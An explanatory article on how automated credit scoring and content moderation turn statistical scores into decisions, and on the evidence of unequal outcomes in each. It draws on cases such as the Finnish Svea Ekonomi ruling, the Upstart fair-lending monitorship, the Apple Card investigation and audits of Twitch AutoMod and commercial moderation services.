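# Bias and fairness in automated credit scoring and content moderation

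## How does a score become a decision about a loan or a post?

Automated credit scoring and content moderation both use statistical prediction to sort very large numbers of cases. A lender estimates how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a loan, and refuses the application or charges more if the estimate is too high. A social media company estimates how likely a post is to break its rules against, for example, hate speech or nudity, and removes or hides the post if the estimate is too high. Researchers who study bias and fairness in these systems examine whether the mistakes and burdens fall more heavily on some groups than on others. They focus mainly on protected groups, which are defined by a trait, such as race, sex or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination.

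Lenders adopted statistics partly to counter prejudice. Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American stores and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The alternative was a credit manager's judgement. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how managers often assumed that women handled money badly or would stop earning once they had children, and typically asked for a male co-signer. A formula weighs the same facts in the same way for everyone, but it did not by itself remove the old assumptions. Early scoring systems used data tied to them until the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s barred lenders from relying on sex or marital status and, soon after, on race and religion.

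### From application to refusal

To build a scoring model, a lender or a specialist firm starts with the records of past borrowers and sorts them into "goods", who paid as agreed, and "bads", who are commonly defined as borrowers who fell at least 90 days behind on a payment or had a worse outcome, such as bankruptcy. The model is trained to predict this outcome, called its target. The builder then looks for facts known at the start of an 18- to 24-month period that distinguish the borrowers who turned out to be goods from those who turned out to be bads, such as earlier missed payments, the share of a credit limit already in use, and the age of the oldest account. A typical model of the kind the Federal Reserve Board described uses eight to fifteen of these characteristics. The builder divides each one into ranges and assigns points to each range, and an applicant's score is the sum of their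 points.

The points usually come from a logistic regression, a method that predicts the logarithm of the odds:

ln(chance of repaying ÷ chance of defaulting) = constant + points for each characteristic

Suppose an applicant's points total 2.94. Her odds of repaying are then about 19 to 1, a default risk of 5 per cent. If she has nearly reached the limits on her credit cards, and this lowers her total by 1.1 points, her odds fall to about 6.3 to 1 and her risk rises to roughly 14 per cent.

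Nothing has been decided yet. The decision needs a threshold, the score above which the lender flags a case, and a flag here means the adverse decision. If this lender refuses everyone with a risk above 10 per cent, the card balances alone have cost her the loan. Another lender with a threshold of 15 per cent would approve her on the same facts. No universal cut-off exists; each lender picks one to suit its business. (Published credit scores run the other way. On the common FICO scale, from 300 to 850, a high number means low risk, so a lender refuses applicants *below* a line. The logic is the same, and it is simpler to think of every score as a score for risk.)

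A loan officer working by hand might have reached a different decision. Officers often applied their criteria one at a time and rejected an application as soon as it failed one. In a points system, a long record of punctual payment can make up for a high balance.

Newer lenders use far more inputs and less transparent models, but they still turn an estimate into a decision. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an American online platform where software decides whether to approve a loan and sets its price, with no human involved.

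### From post to removal

A woman might write on Facebook that a stranger shouted a slur at her on a bus, and quote the slur. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether the post is hate speech. A separate system then determines whether to delete it, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer.

In an invented example, a platform automatically deletes posts that a model scores above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sends those scoring between 0.70 and 0.95 to human reviewers. A post that scores 0.85 goes into the review queue. Meta describes this split in general terms. It says that most posts clearly break the rules or clearly don't, and that people review the unclear ones, in an order based partly on severity.

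The reviewer applies a written rule. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy forbids slurs and direct attacks on people based on race, religious affiliation, sex, disability and several other traits. It allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it, or to use one about themselves or in an empowering way, as long as their intention is clear. If it isn't, Meta may remove the post. The decision therefore depends on how the reviewer interprets a few sentences by a stranger. That interpretation can also affect other posts, because the models learn from thousands of such decisions.

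Meta has since begun introducing more capable AI systems for this work. People still write the policies, train the models and make the hardest decisions, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

### Two kinds of mistake

Statisticians call a flagged case a "positive", which is an awkward word for bad news. A false positive is a wrongful flag: the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, or the platform removes a post that breaks no rule. A false negative is a missed case: the lender approves someone who defaults, or the platform leaves up a post that does break the rules. Here is how the cases might fall among 1,000 loan applicants:

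| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (refused)** | 60 correct refusals | 90 false positives | 150 |
| **Not flagged (approved)** | 40 false negatives | 810 correct approvals | 850 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that actually has the predicted trait, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. The lender wrongly refuses 90 of the 900 people who would repay, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. It approves 40 of the 100 who would default, a false negative rate of 40 per cent. A stricter threshold would refuse more of those 40, but also more of the people who would repay.

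Most of the people this lender refuses would have repaid. This is normal when few borrowers default and prediction is imperfect. In old figures that the Federal Reserve Board reported, only about 40 per cent of new accounts went bad even among people with FICO scores below 520, at the bottom of the scale.

Both mistakes are easy to find in moderation. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, gives an example of each. Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post showing symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allow nudity for medical purposes. Facebook left up a post in Poland that used a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag to urge trans people towards suicide.

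These errors harm different people. A wrongful removal hurts the person who wrote the post, while a missed attack hurts the people it targets, who may belong to another group. In lending, a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, while a default hurts the lender, who bears much of the cost, and the borrower, whose record it damages. A moderation system can therefore harm a group both by wrongly removing its members' posts and by leaving up attacks on them, and counting only one type of error misses part of that harm.

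Base rates are also much lower for posts than for loans. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence is a share of views rather than of posts, but it gives the order of magnitude. If 1,000 of a million posts broke a rule, a system with the error rates from the loan table would catch 600 of them and wrongly delete 99,900 others. That many wrongful deletions would be unworkable, so moderation at scale needs a tiny false positive rate.

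Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of all content, and also at about one removal in ten. The first figure is a share of everything posted, and the second is a share of only what Meta took down. With hundreds of billions of items posted each quarter, even a small fraction of 0.1 per cent is a great many posts. By mid-2026, Meta judged about 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram to be correct.

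### Who knows what the right answer was?

Whether a borrower crosses the 90-day line is an observable fact, although someone had to choose that line. But the lender sees repayment only for people it approved. Coots and colleagues had monthly repayments for 79,251 loans that the platform had funded. They also had a separate set of 125,345 applications, some approved and some denied, and the denied ones have no repayment history.

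The lender in the table knows that it refused 150 people, but it can only infer the split into 60 and 90, for instance from similar people who did get loans. It can measure its losses from false negatives to the dollar, but it cannot directly observe its false positives, which are the mistakes that matter most to a refused applicant.

Unlike a lender, a platform can check samples of both the posts it removed and the posts it left up. But no later event shows whether a post was hateful in the way that a missed payment shows a default. Meta's *Precision* explains that people label a sample of removed items as truly violating or not. Sometimes two people review the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. A "false positive" in moderation is therefore a disagreement between one judgement and a later, more careful one.

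Moderation statistics can change because reviewers label content differently. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how people labelled the samples. The policy can also change. Meta's earlier list of banned expressions about protected groups included "I don't respect", but the current list does not. Removing the same sentence may therefore be correct under one version of the policy and a false positive under the next.

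### Three things people mean by "bias"

To a statistician, bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, which would have been bias against a group only if the extra removals had fallen mainly on that group. Lending offers a clearer case, in which Coots and colleagues trained a risk model on the platform's own inputs, which did not include sex, and found that the model overestimated the risk of lending to women.

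Others use "bias" to mean unequal outcomes, whether or not the estimates are accurate. The Federal Reserve Board found that Black and Hispanic Americans had lower credit scores on average than non-Hispanic white and Asian Americans, so a single threshold would tend to refuse more of them. In the same data, from 2003 and 2004, Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments somewhat more often than other people with the same score. The scores therefore underestimated Black borrowers' risk, which is a statistical bias in their favour, even though a single threshold would tend to refuse them more often. Whether the scores were "biased against" Black borrowers depends on which meaning is intended.

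The third meaning is wrongful discrimination, a moral or legal judgment that cannot be made from measurements alone. Lawyers distinguish between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more, without sufficient justification. A lender would typically cite creditworthiness as the justification. Even if a court accepts this, the moral question may remain open because, as the New York State Department of Financial Services points out, income, assets and credit history themselves reflect a long history of discrimination.

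In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. By their definition, a credit program that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames is biased, but one that turns down people who persistently fail to pay their bills is not. Deciding what is unfair requires value judgements, which data cannot settle because they depend on how much one outcome matters against another. How many good borrowers may a lender refuse in order to avoid one default? If the purpose of a slur is unclear, should the post stay up or come down? Every working system has answers to questions like these built into it, even if its designers never discussed them.

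Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' attitudes, as when a loan program penalises applicants for living in a poor neighbourhood because its designers hold a stereotype about the people there. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. The breast cancer post is a fair example. The words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image, but the nudity detector failed to take them into account. Meta later improved its handling of such text, and in 30 days of early 2023 the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the older system would have deleted.

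Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when the people or customs around it are no longer those it was designed for. The scoring of recent immigrants to the United States may be an example. The Federal Reserve Board found that their credit scores were somewhat lower than their repayment warranted, apparently because their short credit records resemble those of young people, who default more often. But if immigrants were already applying for credit in large numbers when the builders chose their data, the bias was in the design from the start and was not emergent.

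## What unequal outcomes have been found in credit scoring?

Lenders rarely publish their models or their results by group, so public evidence of unequal outcomes in credit scoring comes mainly from a tribunal decision in Finland, two state investigations in the United States, an audit that one company agreed to, and academic studies of mortgages. The strength of this evidence varies. A tribunal makes findings after hearing both sides, whereas a settlement records a regulator's allegations and what the company agreed to pay and change, often without admitting them.

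### Scoring people by their group

The Finnish case is the clearest because the lender openly used protected traits. In July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated area, who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no missed payments in the company's own records or in the credit register, and the company did not ask about his income. It relied on a score based on his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence.

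The scoring system calculated how common bad credit records were in each group and gave fewer points to groups with higher rates. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. If, hypothetically, 10 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women had bad records, even the 90 per cent of men with clean records would start with fewer points than women who matched them in everything else. This applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

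In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that the company had discriminated on several grounds. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) sets out the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal accepted that a lender may assess creditworthiness, but took this to mean examining the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets. It would not let a lender decide solely on how other people with the same traits had behaved. It noted that EU law forbids using sex as an actuarial factor in financial services. It also found that sorting by first language amounts to sorting by ethnicity, and that speakers of minority languages fared even worse than Finnish speakers. The company had also scored applicants by area, but the tribunal found it had shown nothing to connect an area's average with one resident's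 ability to repay. But the tribunal thought age might be acceptable in assessing young applicants.

Men defaulted more often than women, but the company still could not count that against an individual man.

The tribunal banned the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. Svea Ekonomi replied that no outside body should define its credit criteria. The company said it would appeal but never did, so the decision is final. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting, in a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The Ombudsman added that other creditors apparently used similar scoring. In 2020 the Finnish financial supervisor recommended that other banks take the tribunal's interpretation into account (FIN-FSA, 2020).

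### The college as an input

A lender in the United States could still judge applicants by a group average, even though it could not openly score them by sex. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office made public its case against Earnest, a private student loan company, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle the case but denied the allegations and denied breaking any law.

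The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the case, describes a scorecard for people refinancing student loans. Earnest's staff chose inputs and weights that they expected to predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of the average rate at which a college's borrowers default. An applicant who had never missed a payment could therefore lose points because other people from her college had defaulted. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. It published no approval rates by race, so the size of the gap is unknown.

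Earnest also had a rule that involved no prediction. Until June 2023, it automatically refused people who had neither citizenship nor at least a green card, the American permit for permanent residence, before they had finished applying. The office alleged only that the rule created a *risk* of unequal outcomes by national origin, a weaker claim than the one about colleges.

The allegation about Earnest's human underwriters is the most instructive for automated scoring. Until 2018, they could in practice override the scorecard on both approval and price. Their written policy had a five-page appendix of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. In 2019, Earnest launched a loan for current students. According to the office,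 it designed that product's model, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model predicts what an underwriter would have decided, so it accounts for repayment only as far as the underwriters judged it well. If the underwriters had favoured certain colleges, a model that copied them perfectly would do the same, and its developers would count this as accuracy.

Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact, so it may not have known whether they produced a racial gap. Applicants would not have been able to tell either. Employees who rejected applications manually chose the reasons from a menu, and some versions of the menu omitted education inputs that had lowered applicants' scores. An employee whose real reason was missing would choose another. The settlement requires Earnest to keep the Cohort Default Rate and school rank out of its models,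 drop the green-card rule, and test its underwriting models every year.

### Upstart and its monitor

An earlier dispute over Upstart also involved colleges. Upstart is an online platform that uses machine learning to assess borrowers for partner banks. Its model predicts each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early, and a pricing engine turns the predictions into an interest rate. Upstart declines the application if the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum.

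The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded in *Educational Redlining* (2020) that Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. In one comparison, cited by Senator Warren's office in a review for a group of senators, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December 2020 it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

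By then Upstart had changed its model to group colleges by the income of their graduates instead of the average admission test scores of their entrants. It also adjusted that income for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of these minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10 per cent above the average for its group, so the model treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000. The monitor tested this revised model and took no position on the advocacy group's original complaint, which its results neither confirm nor refute.

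Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) found a disparity in approval rates for Black applicants. It used the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the reference group's. If a lender approves 50 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.84. The monitor considered a disparity large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90. It compared only applicants who met at least one partner bank's minimum requirements, such as a minimum credit score, so the results generally reflect Upstart's model and not the banks' own rules. In the first quarter of 2021, women and Black applicants both had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and people aged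 62 or over had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. Differences in interest rates stayed within the monitor's limits for every group. The ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 a year later, but the public reports omit the exact figures as commercially sensitive.

The monitor stressed that this finding about outcomes did not by itself show a violation of the law. The monitor also looked for inputs that acted as close proxies for race and found no evidence of any. But it had no way to test the new combinations of inputs that a machine-learning model forms as it trains, which makes this result less reassuring.

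Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, told Congress that accurate models approve more people at lower interest rates than traditional models do, especially Black and Hispanic applicants (Girouard (2021) was speaking for his own product). He was comparing Upstart with other lenders, while the monitor compared Black and white applicants at Upstart, so his claim and the monitor's finding could both be true. The company called racial gaps in approval an industry-wide challenge rooted in decades of inequity, including in credit scores, as National Mortgage News reported in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

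The monitor also asked whether Upstart could have used a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. It retrained the core model on many combinations of the existing inputs, and in its third report Relman Colfax (2022) described two candidates. "Model 2" raised the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants and was practically indistinguishable from the original at identifying defaulters. About 3.7 per cent more applicants would have accepted loans, and the lenders and investors behind the loans might have lost around 3.6 per cent of expected profit. That profit estimate assumes the original model's forecasts were exactly right, which they were not, since the model had predicted more defaults on older loans than occurred. "Model 4" raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, with 10.5 per cent more accepted loans and a 12.2 per cent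 fall in expected profit. The monitor did not recommend it.

Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so it never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. The parties also failed to agree on a rule for future cases. The monitor would have accepted an alternative whose accuracy fell within the range the original model might achieve. Upstart wanted to measure the difference in accuracy directly, and it thought the monitor's method would sacrifice too much accuracy. The monitorship ended without resolving this disagreement, though Upstart had adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations (Relman Colfax, 2024). The monitor warned that a lender that insists on exactly equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model. This concern is reasonable because developers tune the original model to score as high as possible on the same measure used for the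 comparison.

### Apple Card and "equivalent credit characteristics"

The monitor compared approval rates without adjusting for applicants' credit records. In the Apple Card investigation, a regulator did adjust for them and found nothing unlawful.

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share property. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap in his own marriage. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, reviewed the files and within days raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. Many other customers also complained.

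The New York State Department of Financial Services examined applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, made between the card's launch and the first complaints. It concluded that women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes, and found no policy of giving women lower limits and no violation of fair lending law. Goldman Sachs explained each decision that had drawn a complaint, citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records. For example, only one might be named on the mortgage, or one might hold several cards and the other only one.

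The Department used regression analysis, which in simplified form looks like this:

outcome = constant + *b* × (applicant is a woman) + weights × credit characteristics

The weights account for the part of the outcome associated with the credit characteristics, and *b* measures any remaining difference between women and men. If *b* is close to zero, the bank treats a woman and a man with the same record alike. In an invented example, a lender ignores sex and approves 90 per cent of people with long credit records and 50 per cent of people with a thin file, meaning few accounts or few years of history.

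| | Men applying | Men approved | Women applying | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long record** | 800 | 720 | 400 | 360 |
| **Thin file** | 200 | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 820 | 1,000 | 660 |

A regression that controls for the length of the record gives *b* = 0. The adverse impact ratio is 660 ÷ 820, or about 0.80, which would have led the Upstart monitor to look for another model. Both calculations are correct. The regression tests whether the lender treats women differently from men with the same records. It can't show whether the lender's criteria exclude more women, because it holds those criteria fixed.

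It also cannot show whether the criteria are accurate. Suppose the women with thin files in the table would repay as reliably as the people with long records, perhaps because many had managed household debts in a husband's name. The lender would then be wrongly refusing many women, and *b* would still be zero.

Relman Colfax left out such controls because, the firm argued in 2021, they can hide the effect under investigation when a system is fully automated. They are more useful for showing whether a loan officer with discretion treats similar people differently. Even when a risk score is justified, another score may work as well with a less unequal impact.

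The Apple Card result is therefore good evidence against the original charge that the bank judged women by a different standard. It provides much less evidence about whether the bank's standard was fair. The Department did not publish the list of characteristics it controlled for, the size of *b*, or overall approval rates for women and men. It did acknowledge that lawful scoring can perpetuate inequality, and gave the example of payday loans, which are small, expensive and short-term. Payday lenders typically do not report loans that borrowers repay, but unpaid loans frequently appear on credit reports, so people who depend on these loans can damage their scores and have little chance to improve them.

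### Mortgage prices and mortgage refusals

Researchers have far more data on mortgages, and two mortgage studies appear to disagree about how much discrimination remains. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines interest rates on loans that pass through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that guarantee mortgages, and on loans that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures.

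The guarantee is central to their argument. On an ordinary loan, a lender can say it charged a borrower more because she was more likely to default, and researchers without the lender's full file cannot rule this out. On a guaranteed loan, the guarantor bears most of the loss from a default. If two borrowers pose the same risk by the guarantor's own measures, default risk is a poor explanation for any difference in what the lender charges them.

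Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They estimated the total cost at more than $450 million a year. Fintech lenders, which take applications online, had similar gaps to other lenders on mortgages for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. These findings predate much of the machine learning in use today, but they still count against the common hope that replacing loan officers' decisions with software would be enough to remove disparities.

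Part of the gap may have another explanation. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower rate. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argued in 2021, using FHA loans, that groups differ in how often they do this. If so, comparing rates alone could make a different choice of contract look like a higher price.

After their work on prices, Bhutta and Hizmo studied refusals with Daniel Ringo in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025). Their confidential data included the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the government-run or government-backed software that lenders use to check whether a mortgage meets its standards. The software does not receive the applicant's race, but it recommended approval less often for minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means or the value of the home. The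 risk factors they could observe explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

That remainder might reflect discrimination by lenders, or facts in the application that the researchers' data lacked. The software's recommendations offered a way to check, because the software uses more of the application than the researchers had but is not given the applicant's race. If its recommendations still differ between racial groups after the researchers adjust for everything they can observe, some risk factor missing from their data must be responsible. Bhutta and colleagues found evidence of such factors, which account for at least part of the remaining gap, and concluded that differential treatment has played a more limited role in recent refusals than earlier research suggested.

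People still had considerable influence over the outcome. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021) noted in an earlier draft that lenders often set tougher standards than the software, so a favourable recommendation did not guarantee a mortgage.

The two studies are compatible. A lender can approve two people by the same standard and then charge one of them more, so the unexplained gap can be small in refusals and larger in prices. But the conclusion about refusals has the same limit as the Apple Card result. It assumes that credit scores and borrowing levels are fair measures of risk, and covers only disparities that those measures don't explain.

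### Where the cases part ways

Finland is the only place where any of these lenders has been shown to have used a protected trait in a score. Elsewhere, the disputed inputs were colleges, credit histories and underwriters' past decisions. Most of the results are also hard for outsiders to check, because Massachusetts released no approval rates, New York released no regression coefficients, the Upstart monitor released no exact ratios, and the data on mortgage refusals are confidential.

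The main disagreement is over which applicants count as alike. The New York regulator and the study of mortgage refusals compared people with similar credit records. The Upstart monitor compared everyone who met a partner bank's minimum requirements and did not adjust further for credit records, reasoning that this can hide a disparity caused by the credit criteria themselves. The Finnish tribunal did not allow a lender to decide solely from the behaviour of similar people, even where the statistics were right. A lender could pass the New York test and still have a ratio below the monitor's threshold of 0.90, as the lender in the table does.

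Data from more applications would not resolve this, because researchers have to choose what to compare before they can analyze the data. Repayment records can show whether a score overstates one group's risk, but only among people who got loans.

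## What unequal outcomes have been found in content moderation?

Researchers can test a moderation system from the outside by submitting posts they have written and seeing whether the posts stay up. They can't test a lender this way, because they can't send a bank 100,000 invented applicants. Much of the evidence on moderation therefore comes from experiments, which give error rates on text that the researchers chose. Cases from the platforms themselves show what happened to real users, but rarely show how often it happened.

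A moderation system that reacts to the wrong features of a text can both remove a group's harmless posts and leave up attacks on that group. Moving the threshold for removal reduces one of these errors only by adding to the other. For example, a filter that flags all messages containing a certain anti-gay slur, and no others, would remove a gay man's joke about himself that uses the slur, but leave up a polite message arguing that schools should not hire gay men. Adding more slurs to the list would remove more jokes and still miss the polite message.

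### AutoMod on Twitch

Twitch is a live video website where viewers type comments into a chat beside the stream. Streamers can switch on AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that holds suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod between December 2024 and January 2025. They used bots to post more than 107,000 comments from four research collections of hateful and harmless writing, and to record which ones AutoMod held and which appeared in the chat. The streams were private so that nobody outside the team would have to read the comments.

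At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22 per cent of the hateful messages, so its false negative rate was 78 per cent. It also flagged 16 per cent of the harmless ones. The results varied a great deal between collections:

| Collection | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **SBIC** (real posts; "hateful" if every annotator found them offensive) | 19% | 9% |
| **DynaHate** (text that people wrote to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
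| **ToxiGen** (machine-written implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| **Implicit Hate Corpus** (real implicit hate) | 6% | 3% |

AutoMod missed nearly all implicit hate, which is hostility expressed without slurs or swear words, such as an insulting stereotype presented as a fact. On the DynaHate messages, it flagged hateful and harmless text at the same rate.

Two further tests point to the reason. The researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then flagged all 110. They also had the language model GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod flagged 89.5 per cent of these sentences on its middle setting and 98.5 per cent on its strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses of such words when the intent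 is clear.

The 98.5 per cent figure shows that AutoMod held back nearly all messages containing one of these phrases, even when the context made them harmless. Surrounding messages made no difference either, as AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the team sent them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones. The figure does not estimate how often AutoMod holds back ordinary conversation about race or disability, because the researchers chose the phrases for their sensitivity. The table shows far lower rates for most other harmless text, and a held message can still appear if a moderator approves it.

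### Five commercial services

Websites can also use a technology company's moderation service, which scores each comment and lets the website decide what to do with it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five such services in 2024. One was Perspective, made by Google's sister company Jigsaw and used by the *New York Times*, among others. The table gives the results for two collections: HateXplain, a set of short posts with mostly explicit hate, and SBIC, which the Twitch team also drew from.

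| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit (SBIC): harmless posts flagged | Implicit (SBIC): hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| **Google** | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| **Microsoft** | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| **OpenAI** | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| **Perspective** | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Where hate is usually expressed in obvious words, all five services flagged at least 40 per cent of the harmless posts. Where it is usually expressed without them, three of the services missed between 42 and 55 per cent of the hateful posts. Google missed fewer, but it also flagged half of the harmless posts.

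Both collections are harder to classify than everyday conversation, so the services would probably flag a much smaller share of posts on a real site. The results also depend on the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75 per cent of hateful texts and flagged only 1 per cent of harmless ones. But it scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83 per cent of the time, so a customer who lowered the threshold would have caught many more hateful texts.

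Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen examples about Jewish people, half of which were hateful and half harmless. It must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its scores ranked hateful text above harmless text no more often than chance, so no threshold would have separated the two. A site that relied on this service would remove most antisemitic text, along with almost all harmless text that resembled these examples.

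Differences like this could arise because the examples about one group are harder than those about another. To rule that out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the word for the group in each sentence, for instance replacing a word for a minority with one for the corresponding majority. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.7, that increase would be enough to move a sentence scored 0.5 out of the safe range. The effect was smaller for words about women and Black people. Words for Latino people often scored *lower* than words for white people, so the services did not penalise every minority.

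The researchers also read 928 of the wrongful flags and 1,086 of the missed cases. Implicit hate accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the misses, depending on the service. The wrongful flags included neutral statements that only named a group, factual descriptions, and counter-speech, in which someone repeats a hateful remark to object to it. Some of the apparent errors may have come from wrong labels in the collections rather than from the services, since the researchers judged 13 per cent of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful.

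### Reclaimed slurs and dialects

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it about themselves with affection or pride, so the same sentence can be harmless from one person and abusive from another. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, using a collection they built called QueerReclaimLex. They made 109 templates by cutting the slur out of tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. One template is about the importance of friendships across generations of [slur] people. They then filled each gap with different anti-LGBTQ slurs.

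Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results, two for each combination of template and slur. They labelled every post twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the author did not. They also noted whether the wording showed that the author was a member. The researchers then asked five models to rate the harm of each post.

The language models did worst on posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group, which is where a human reader would have most reason to relax. Their F1 score on these posts was at most 0.24. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are truly harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags:

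F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model flags 60 per cent of harmful posts, but only 15 per cent of the posts it flags are harmful, its F1 score is 0.24. Telling the models who the author was and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little.

F1 exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It tends to fall when harmful posts are rare, as they probably are among people using a slur about themselves, even if the model is no worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. The templates also came only from tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, had rated highly toxic, so they are all difficult cases for software. The study gives good evidence that models misclassify reclaimed slurs, but it can't be used to estimate what share of queer people's posts a platform removes.

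Dialect poses a related problem, since people may write in an unfamiliar grammar without using any sensitive words. When annotators mislabel dialect in training data, the resulting errors can be false positives or false negatives. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models that detect disinformation (false news and claims) rather than hate speech. They used software to rewrite existing true and false texts in 50 English dialects, from Appalachian to Singaporean. For example, a false claim that cold weather causes the flu could appear in Jamaican Creole. The claim is still false, so a good detector should classify it the same way.

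Detectors trained only on standard American English missed more disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects when tested on human-written text. Detectors trained on dialect text instead mainly made the opposite error, wrongly flagging more true text in 43 of the 50. Adding standard English back into the training data made the detectors over-flag all 50 dialects and raised the false positive rate by an average of 11.3 percentage points, though one older model accounted for much of that increase.

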